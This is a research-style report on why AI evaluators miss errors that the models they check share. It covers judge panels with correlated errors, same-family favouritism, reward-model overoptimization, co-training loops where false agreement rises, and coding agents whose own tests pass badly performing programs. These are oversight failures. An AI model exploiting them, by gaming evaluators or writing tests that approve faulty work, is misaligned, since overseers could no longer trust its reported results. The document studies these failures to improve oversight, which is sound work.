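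Low confidence is a useful warning when a question is visibly hard, but much less useful when a model has a clear but mistaken rule. A programmer who forgets that 180 degrees makes a straight line has no reason to doubt the code. Similarly, a model that has read the same false claim in hundreds of places may state it with high confidence. If the judge learned from the same places, it will be highly confident too.

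*Repeated sampling* means asking a model the same question several times and looking for variation in its answers. It exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not a stable misreading. Chauhan and colleagues' self-trained model, with its planted "at most" error, gave the true answer in at most 3% of samples. If the samples are independent, ten samples per question would contain no true answer at least 74% of the time. A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single model. On the tricky questions above, where each model is wrong 55% of the time, a panel of 101 such models would reach the wrong majority about 84% of the time.

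A second review may miss an error because the reviewer shares the proposer's false belief or because the earlier conversation biases it towards approval. Reviewing in a new session removes only the second cause. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites work by Tsui showing that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output but do correct identical errors presented as someone else's. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them in four ways. Every arrangement missed more than 70% of the errors. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. After Song excluded a run with unverifiable records, the fresh session was not reliably better than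 the single review.

The errors in this study were planted, and the model had no particular reason to share them. Even in this easier case, a review that finds nothing is weak evidence that a document is free of errors. Suppose one document in ten contains a certain error, and a reviewer that never raises a false alarm catches 27% of such errors. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the document contains the error falls only from 10% to about 7.5%, and if the reviewer shares the error, the chance stays at 10%.

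### Correlated evidence in AI debate

AI debate is a proposed way to check claims that are too complex for a judge to assess directly. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025, one model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller and smaller claims. The guarantee that an honest prover can succeed requires this breakdown to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts don't change the verdict on the whole. One way to make it stable is to support each small claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote.

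*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed note by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines what happens when evidence isn't independent. If 21 independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.4 times in a million. If all 21 instead rely on the same flawed source, which is wrong for 10% of claims, each piece still has an error rate of 10%, so checking pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the shared error. But the majority is now wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces that rely on that source doesn't reduce this.

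Weaker correlations matter too. In terms of variance, n pieces of evidence are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01 the limit is 100. That sounds harmless, because 100 independent pieces would almost never produce a wrong majority. However, the variance doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. The note therefore applies Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far above its average. For a large number of pieces, each wrong with probability p < ½, the chance of a wrong majority can be as high as

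ρp(1 − p) / [ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²].

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.6%, however much evidence the prover adds.

The note's claim that its single flawed source is the worst case for any given correlation is too strong. When ρ = 1, the formula gives 36%, but the majority is wrong only 10% of the time. For small correlations, the worst case looks more like Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, a few claims for which every piece of evidence is about as reliable as a coin toss. The formula is still a valid upper limit, and the basic objection still holds.

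Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already conceded that calls to the oracles, the sources of judgement in their protocol, can't verify independence, and they list the problem as open. Their theorem is correct if its assumptions hold, as the note accepts. The note's partial remedy is to estimate ρ from past debates and distrust the majority vote whenever the resulting limit is too high. The estimate requires past claims whose truth someone has established by other means, and a patient adversary could behave well until its record looked clean.

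## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Two large studies from 2025 found that language models give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, even when competing companies built them. In both studies, more accurate models had more errors in common. Newer results mostly agree, although some of the overlap may come from the test questions rather than the models.

### Matching wrong answers

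In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took models' answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the team counted how often their answers matched on questions both got wrong.

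When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company has publicly stated a connection.

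On HELM, accuracy affected how often two models gave the same wrong answer far more than origin did. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate, but coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, origin mattered slightly more than accuracy. The same increase in accuracy added five percentage points, while sharing a company added seven and sharing an architecture added eight.

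Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges that accepted an answer if it matched their own. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the model under test answers 60 correctly, and both are correct on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match on nine of those, the judge accepts 55 right answers and nine wrong ones, so the model scores 64 instead of 60. They found inflated scores for models less accurate than their judge, especially models from the same company as the judge. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because it rejected their right answers on questions it got wrong. In a self-improvement loop, a judge like this would hold back a proposer that had become more accurate than the judge.

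Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what accuracy predicts:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. For the two models in the earlier yes/no example, each right 90% of the time, that is 82% of questions. They agree on 91%, so κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% counts as close to one that gives it 49%.

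The team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. κ rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions.

They then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, marked 71% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities, which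 would help test whether similarity causes the higher marks.

### Newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on RewardBench, a benchmark where a judge picks the better of two answers. The correlation between different versions of Google's Gemini was about the same, at 0.40. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, so these results fit the 2025 finding that capable models resemble each other, but the study does not identify the cause.

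*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

### What 21 judges are worth

The formula for correlated evidence in AI debate applies to judges as well. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the average of k votes has 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the error variance that it would have with independent judges. A panel of k judges is therefore worth

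k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judge configurations, made up of seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions support statements such as "colour: silver". The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel is equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

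The correlation between errors was 0.53 for two prompts given to the same model and 0.34 for different models. By the formula, seven models with one prompt each would be worth 2.3 independent votes, and the other 14 configurations would add only about a quarter of a vote.

The panel was still useful. It was right on about 95% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. However, the team accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with them, which favours the panel in this comparison.

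Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used labels that don't depend on the models. In three of the four tests, 100 people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. RewardBench supplies its own labels. The nine judges came from seven model families, and each test had 1,000 items:

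| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's benefit, because finding the best judge takes labelled cases. On MNLI, the judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so using all nine would be 4.5 points more accurate, on average, than picking one at random.

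Even when all the judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On MNLI, the nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. With independent errors, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46. Using only the best judge from each model family didn't help either, as those seven judges were worth 1.93 independent votes. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

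### What the formula leaves out

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three kinds of human-labelled item. By the formula above, the 32 models were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes on the three kinds, no more than Kohli's panel of nine.

But the formula counts only whether a vote matches the reference label. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a sentence pair neutral, 30 say the second sentence follows from the first, and ten see a contradiction. The formula treats both minority answers as the same error, although one is three times as common among people. Li and colleagues therefore compared the panel's share of votes for each label with the human shares, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolated to an unlimited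 number of similar models, the figures were 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A third measure, based on how varied the models' departures from human opinion are, gave 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. The number of people a panel can replace therefore depends on whether it is used to get a correct majority, to estimate how opinion divides, or to gather a variety of views.

The average correlation is also a poor measure of how often every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two benchmarks. The models were all wrong together on 3.3% of the questions in one and 3.0% in the other, far more often than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The gap remained when the pool had only one model per company. These questions matter most for a safety check because no way of combining those models' answers can get them right.

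### Could the questions be to blame?

Two models can make the same mistakes because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one option attracts three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally, two models that err independently will match with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%. That is almost the average that Kim and colleagues found. The expected agreement in κ also assumes equally tempting options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this assumption by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

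Tempting wrong options can't explain why, on the same questions, models from one company share mistakes more often than other models do. Shared mistakes are also harmful even when tempting options cause them, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the proposer will still approve it. However, exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, and the shop's customers don't supply a list of options, so the rates on these leaderboards may not apply to the shop.

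Faulty answer keys could even produce the link between accuracy and matching errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of questions, and two good models both give the true answer to all of them. The test records these as matching errors. If both models are really wrong on another 4% and match on a third of those, their measured agreement on questions where both are marked wrong is (4 + 1.3)/8, or 67%. For two weaker models that are really wrong together on 36%, the same calculation gives (4 + 12)/40, or 40%. In a small exploratory test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and lists flawed questions as one possible cause.

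Difficulty seems to explain less. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This preserves the effect of difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, and removes any other connection between the judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But this test counts an item as easy if people find it obvious, even if it is tricky for every model, so the test can't rule out difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense as an explanation.

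Disputed labels also account for some of the correlation. When people are split, a model that chooses the second most popular label has arguably made no mistake. On the MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the errors came from calling a pair a contradiction, perhaps only because the models use the word more broadly than the annotators did. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes instead of 2.18. This improvement is small and evidently leaves most of the correlation unexplained.

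### Favouring one's own family

A judge can also prefer an answer because its style is familiar, even if the answer contains no error. This favouritism is hard to measure because a judge that gives high marks to models from its own family may be recognising better answers.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a crossed design. Models from four open-weight families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers. The judge from the Yi family favoured Yi's answers, giving them 49.7% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Yi judge's scores alone didn't reveal this, because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four and the favouritism raised them to about the same level as the other families' answers,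 which the judge gave 50.1% on average.

To see why comparing judges works, write judge j's average support for family c as

P(j, c) = ½ + b(c) + g(j, c),

where b is the general strength of the family's answers and g is the extra support from that particular judge. If one judge's marks for two families are compared, the difference includes the difference in b. If the family stays fixed and the judge changes, b cancels out. All figures in the table are in percentage points:

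| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Apparent bias if each judge is studied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |

To further check quality, human annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Accounting for their verdicts did not weaken the same-family effect. Adjusting statistically for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity may be part of the cause, though the study can't establish this. The order of the answers was a much larger problem. The judges changed their choice of winner in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places, so Awuni and colleagues averaged both orders to cancel this effect.

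The design removes differences in answer quality, but it can't fully separate favouritism from shared error. If Yi's judge and answering model make the same mistake, the judge's approval of that mistake also raises the lift. Separating the two would require questions with known answers, to test whether a judge still prefers its own family's wrong answers when it would not have given them itself. The experiment also covers only older open-weight models and open-ended prompts, not code or mathematics.

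### When does another evaluator add information?

An extra evaluator is useful if it rejects errors that the existing one accepts, without rejecting too many good answers. Suppose the shop's agent is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and the correlations from RewardBench hold for the shop. One possible judge is a leading model from another company that is also wrong 10% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the agent's. According to the joint-error formula, it would catch 52 of the agent's errors and reject 52 right answers. An open-weight judge that is wrong 25% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would catch 66 errors but reject 216 right answers.

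The open-weight judge is better if a person can settle each disagreement, though the person would have to review 282 cases instead of 104. If the shop discards every rejected answer, the more accurate judge is probably better. In a majority vote, a weak judge can make the result worse, however much it differs from the other judges. Even a strong judge can add little or make the result worse if it repeats the others' errors. Kohli found that removing any one of six judges from a panel of nine improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini, whose errors correlated closely with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

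A mixed panel works best when its members are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. With the same number of judgments, Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy from three model families with one prompt each, and 89.9% from one family with three prompts. The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate, less similar ones. In every test, this raised the variety of the panel's errors by at least a quarter and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same items, so part of the accuracy gain may come from selecting panels that happened to do well on those items.

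A program adds information when its standard of correctness comes from outside the models. For example, the shop could use one to calculate the last day for a return from the delivery date and the calendar. It wouldn't miscount across two public holidays, as both models might. But if the agent's model wrote the program, it could repeat the model's misreading of the terms, as happened with the answer keys in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment. The program would also check only the date, not whether the rest of the answer helped the customer.

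People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on items where nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. That comparison is rough, because the human figure is from other questions and part of every forecasting error comes from the event being unpredictable. Both results compare people with other people and models with other models, so they don't show how often a person makes the same mistake as a model, which is what the shop needs to know. Kohli's items couldn't show this, because human opinion defined the right answer.

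A person's reliability depends on the task. Two specialists who checked product descriptions for Scarinci and colleagues agreed on 99% of 400 cases. Two trained annotators who chose the better of two open-ended answers for Awuni and colleagues agreed only 67% of the time. One reviewer may therefore be enough to check a returns deadline, but not to decide which of two polite replies is better.

Sending people only the cases on which models disagree saves work but misses the errors that models share. The frequency of these errors varies widely. The specialist who first reviewed the product data found no mistakes in 100 unanimous verdicts, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. On MNLI, 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. The shop can't assume that either rate applies to its own agent and judge, so people also need to review some of the answers on which the two agree.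 Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each combination of model and judge, since a judge that scores one model accurately may score another far too high.

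## Do shared errors grow when proposer and evaluator train each other?

Kim, Goel and their colleagues compared finished models that had not influenced one another. In a self-improvement loop, the proposer learns from the evaluator's verdicts, and in some designs the evaluator also learns from the proposer's answers. The overlap between their mistakes can then change from round to round. Even a fixed evaluator, which is the simpler case, can mislead a proposer.

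### Optimising against a fixed, flawed evaluator

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimised for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as true quality. They trained and tested smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

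The small model's score kept rising, but the true score rose only at first and then fell. The curves for the true score were close to

R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero.

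Best-of-n selection moves the model by d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, picking the best of ten answers would raise the true score by 0.90, the best of 1,000 by 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the true score using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the measured score can't explain the fall in the true score. With such noise, selection would favor noise as well as real quality, as in Hu and Tang's winner's curse, but the true score would still rise with the measured one, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is of a more harmful kind or something other than noise is at work. Selecting answers that the small model systematically overrates would produce such a fall.

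Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between measured and true score was almost the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the results, using GPT-4's verdicts as the truth. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula probably matters less than the shape of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't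 use that study to calculate how many extra comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

Testing the evaluator before the loop starts doesn't remove the problem. *EPC* (2026), which presents a protocol for measuring how an evaluator's preferences affect an agent, warns that an agent that keeps adapting to feedback can become coupled even to a well-calibrated evaluator.

### How a wrong label comes back as a reward

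In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator never changed. *False Frontiers* examines Dr. Zero, a system in which two models train each other. One model, the question writer, reads a source document and writes a question with an answer, which serves as the label. The other, the solver, searches for evidence and answers the question five times. Each model evaluates the other, because the label determines which of the solver's answers count as right, and the solver's answers determine the question writer's reward.

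If k of the solver's five answers match the label, the question writer receives (5 − k)/4, or nothing if none or all of them match. One match earns 1, and four matches earn 0.25. The rule is meant to favour questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

Suppose a document gives 1923 as the year a bridge opened, but the question writer's label is 1932. If all five of the solver's answers are 1923, none matches the label and the question earns no reward. But if one of the five is 1932, the question earns the full reward, just as a hard question would. Training on the label also makes the solver more likely to answer 1932 the next time a question draws on this document. If the question writer repeats its mistake and the solver answers 1932, their agreement counts as progress.

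To find out how often this happened, the team saved the documents, labels and answers, and had GPT-6 Astra check them after training, so its verdicts didn't influence the training. It wrote a reference answer from each document and compared the label and the five answers with that reference. It could settle about 86% of the cases in the last round.

False agreement rose from 0.4% in the first round to 6.1% in the third with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% with a 9-billion-parameter one. *False Frontiers* calls this co-cheating but doesn't claim that the models intend it. In this report's terms, it is a coordinated error.

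A wrong label can also make a loop's score too low, when the solver gives the true answer and gets no credit for it. The two effects combine as

agreement − solver's true accuracy = false agreement − lost credit.

In the first round, lost credit was the larger of the two, so the loop slightly underestimated the solver. In the third round, lost credit was only 2.0% for the smaller model and 2.5% for the larger, and the loop overestimated the solver by 4.1 and 6.3 points, respectively. Training had turned some disagreements that would have exposed wrong labels into agreements.

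The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, is a language model, and capable models often share mistakes. If it made the same error as both Qwen models, the audit counted their agreement as correct, so the real rate of false agreement could be higher. It may also have marked correct agreements as false by misreading documents. It could read the source document, though, which makes its task easier than the solver's. The team considered human checks of every training step impractical, but having people check a few hundred verdicts would have shown how far to trust the percentages.

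### More checking, or a different checker?

The team first tried checking each question more thoroughly. In multi-sample verification, the same model answers every new question six times, three with the source document and three without. The loop keeps the question only if the majority answers from both groups match, and this answer replaces the label. This used about 90% more computing, but false agreement in the third round fell only to 5.7% and 7.2%.

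The other remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver scores each question. It permanently assigns each document to group A or B. One extra solver trains only on questions from A and scores those from B, and another does the reverse, so the solver that scores a question has never trained on a label from the same document. The main solver still trains on all the questions.

The table shows the results after three rounds. The last two columns give accuracy on 1,325 questions with known answers from public benchmarks. The untrained models scored 38.4% and 40.9% on these questions.

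| Training method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Loop's overestimate, 4B | Loop's overestimate, 9B | Benchmark accuracy, 4B | Benchmark accuracy, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.1 points | 6.3 points | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Repeated verification | 5.7% | 7.2% | 3.7 | 6.1 | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | −0.7 | −0.3 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 1.7% | −1.9 | −2.2 | 49.1% | 51.5% |

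The benchmark results don't depend on GPT-6 Astra, so they are the best evidence that CrossFit improves the solver and doesn't just raise the auditor's ratings of it. The original loop gained less than two points in three rounds, and CrossFit gained about ten.

CrossFit seems to have worked in two ways. Wrong labels fell from about 25% to 18% of all labels for the smaller model and from 26% to 15% for the larger. The share of the remaining wrong labels that the scoring solver repeated also fell, from 24% to 17% for the smaller model and from 33% to 25% for the larger.

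To separate these effects, the team replayed the same 3,000 saved questions and labels and varied only the training of the solver that scored them:

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The main solver, as in the original loop | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
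| A separate solver, with questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| A separate solver, with documents split as in CrossFit | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate evaluator barely helps if it has learned from the same sources as the proposer. The random split fails for a similar reason, because two questions about the bridge can end up in different groups, and both groups then contain the same wrong date. Only keeping whole documents in separate groups made a large difference.

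The replay figures are close to zero, but 3 to 4% false agreement remained when CrossFit ran in the live loop. *False Frontiers* lists several ways for errors to survive: mistakes from the models' original training, related documents that land in different groups, and a question writer that adapts to whatever the solvers still get wrong. CrossFit also increased compute by 72 to 79%, although training the extra solvers half as much gave nearly the same results in the replay.

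### A misreading that running the program doesn't expose

Some loops get their labels by running code instead of having a model write them. Chauhan and colleagues found in the experiments with the planted "at most" misreading that this removes some errors and leaves others untouched. Before training, the model already made some mistakes about Python. For example, in 61% of samples it rounded numbers ending in .5 incorrectly, turning 54.5 into 55, when Python rounds them to the nearest even number. After three rounds of training on the results of running code, this fell to 4%.

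Running a program can correct a model's mistakes about what the program does, but it can't show whether the program does what the task asks. The answer keys from the model's own programs therefore repeated the "at most" misreading.

Training on those keys changed only which mistakes the model made. In the two runs where the experimenters had planted the misreading less firmly, the share of answers that followed it rose from 75% to 83% in one and 88% in the other. This was mainly because the model made fewer other mistakes, such as miscounting. In the two runs where they had planted it more firmly, the share fell from about 92% to 81%, but other wrong answers replaced the ones that followed the misreading.

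Chauhan and colleagues describe three gates that a task must pass before a loop can directly correct an error:

- The model has to write a task on which the misreading gives a wrong answer.
- The answer key has to contradict the misreading.
- The solver has to produce the key's answer at least occasionally, because the loop trains only on tasks that the solver gets right between one and seven times out of eight.

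The independent key, which came from the copy of the model without the planted error, got tasks through the second gate and partly corrected the "at most" misreading. But the third gate can still block nearly all tasks. The experimenters had also planted a habit of counting from zero, so that the model took "the third smallest" to mean the fourth smallest. The independent key gave the right answer on 395 of 428 such tasks in the first round. The solver almost never did, so only one of these tasks entered the training data in that round, and 73 did over six rounds. The error rate fell only from 100% to 96%. An error that a model makes nearly every time is therefore especially hard for this kind of loop to correct, even with a good evaluator.

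Correcting the "at most" error also produced a new one. Suppose four customers have 1, 2, 2 and 4 items, and the shop asks how many of them may return their goods without a receipt when the limit is three items. Both "at most three" and "fewer than three" give the right answer, three customers. After the correction, the model increasingly included the next value above the limit as well, which gives four. In the run where the correction worked best, the share of answers that were too high on such questions rose from 7% to 38% in three rounds and to 46% in six. Over the same six rounds, the share of correct answers to the questions that expose the old misreading rose from 3% to 88%. A developer who tested only those questions would have seen a large improvement and missed the new error.

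The training tasks did little to rule out the new habit. Only four of the 10,924 tasks about limits had a list that left out the limit. The loop also selected solutions by their final answer alone, and about 11% of the solutions it trained on listed a value above the limit but still reached the right number. Chauhan and colleagues can't tell which of these caused the new error, or whether the way they planted the old error contributed.

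They then asked the model to write the missing tasks. It wrote none among the 2,061 tasks they could check. It often changed the wording of the question, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count. That clause makes the misreading the correct answer, so even an accurate, independent answer key matches it. The copy without the planted error wrote the requested tasks 27% of the time, but it also added such clauses. An independent answer key therefore doesn't protect against the error when the proposer distorts the question.

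The experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model and two random seeds, and the size of the correction varied a lot between runs. The planted errors were also more uniform than natural ones would be.

### Agents that write their own tests

Coding agents often maintain tests along with their program and use those tests to decide whether a change is an improvement. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied seven models in this setup. Each agent wrote a program to play an Atari game and could edit both the program and its tests for ten rounds. The researchers separately measured how well the program played and did not show the agent the result.

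GPT-5.5's tests gave its programs a perfect score in all five games. In Pong, the programs lost by the maximum of 21 points, slightly worse than random play. In Seaquest they scored zero. In Breakout they scored 7.4, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. The other models' tests gave scores between 0.70 and 1.00, and most of their programs also played badly.

We can't tell from these results how much of the problem is shared error. A bad program can pass a test because the test repeats the program's mistake, but also because the test is too easy or covers unrepresentative situations. Guo and colleagues found that weaker agents tended to damage working strategies while their easy tests kept passing. Stronger agents were more stable but still misjudged the conditions their programs would face.

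A short theorem explains why stricter rules for using the same evidence may not help. Let a be the probability of rejecting a harmless change and b the probability of accepting a harmful one. For any rule that uses only what the agent can see,

a + b ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The theorem doesn't claim that an agent's own tests are always this uninformative. If they are, only new evidence can improve the decision.

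The team compared several remedies on Breakout with six of the models, using three runs for each. These are the averages across models:

| Condition for keeping a change | Real Breakout score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The program must beat a trivial one on the agent's tests | 6.1 |
| The agent's own tests decide, and rejected changes are undone | 9.6 (five models) |
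| A hidden outside test decides, and the agent learns only the decision | 21.5 |
| The same outside test, but the agent sees the scores | 15.4 |

The outside test, called SEAL, runs the old and new programs on hidden games and rejects the new one if it does clearly worse. Undoing rejected changes made little difference when the decision was based on the agent's own tests, so the benefit seems to come from the outside evidence. Results varied widely, though, and the model with the best average, 35.1, had runs that differed by 52 points. SEAL protected the programs but didn't make the agents' own tests more informative, which still gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00.

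### When the evaluator's standard moves

An evaluator can also change its standard without sharing a mistake with the proposer. Pu and colleagues warn that if a loop revises its own criteria, a higher score may mean only that the evaluator now measures something else.

Human evaluators also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on a platform where people compare two models' answers and can declare both bad. The share of "both bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models that had not changed, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.4 percentage points a month. At that rate, an unchanged product would appear almost 17 points worse after a year. Most of the trend disappeared when the researchers subtracted the change seen in other unchanged models over the same months. Unlike false agreement, which makes products look better, this drift makes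 them look worse, so a loop that compares current scores with scores from months earlier could reject real improvements.

When two models train in turn, improving one changes what the other is trained to do. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) reran R-Zero, a loop in which a question writer is trained to produce questions that the solver gets right about half the time. The fourth question writer's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again, although each new writer was meant to pose harder questions than the last.

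Fan and colleagues explain such swings with a simple model. Suppose the questions are slightly too hard, so training pushes the question writer towards easier ones. Meanwhile, the solver improves so much that even the old questions are too easy, and the question writer should have moved towards harder ones. Coupled training can therefore go back and forth instead of steadily building up shared errors. Their alternative trains the question writer first, against a fixed solver, and then trains the solver. It improved average scores by 10.9 points over the untrained models, but it also used outside documents and a different source of labels, so the gain can't be credited to training the two separately alone.

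A partly fixed standard can limit how far an evaluator drifts. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together in stages. In one version, it selects evaluators by

Q = ½·(accuracy on good labelled cases) + ¼·(accuracy on bad labelled cases) + ¼·(share of adversarial cases rejected).

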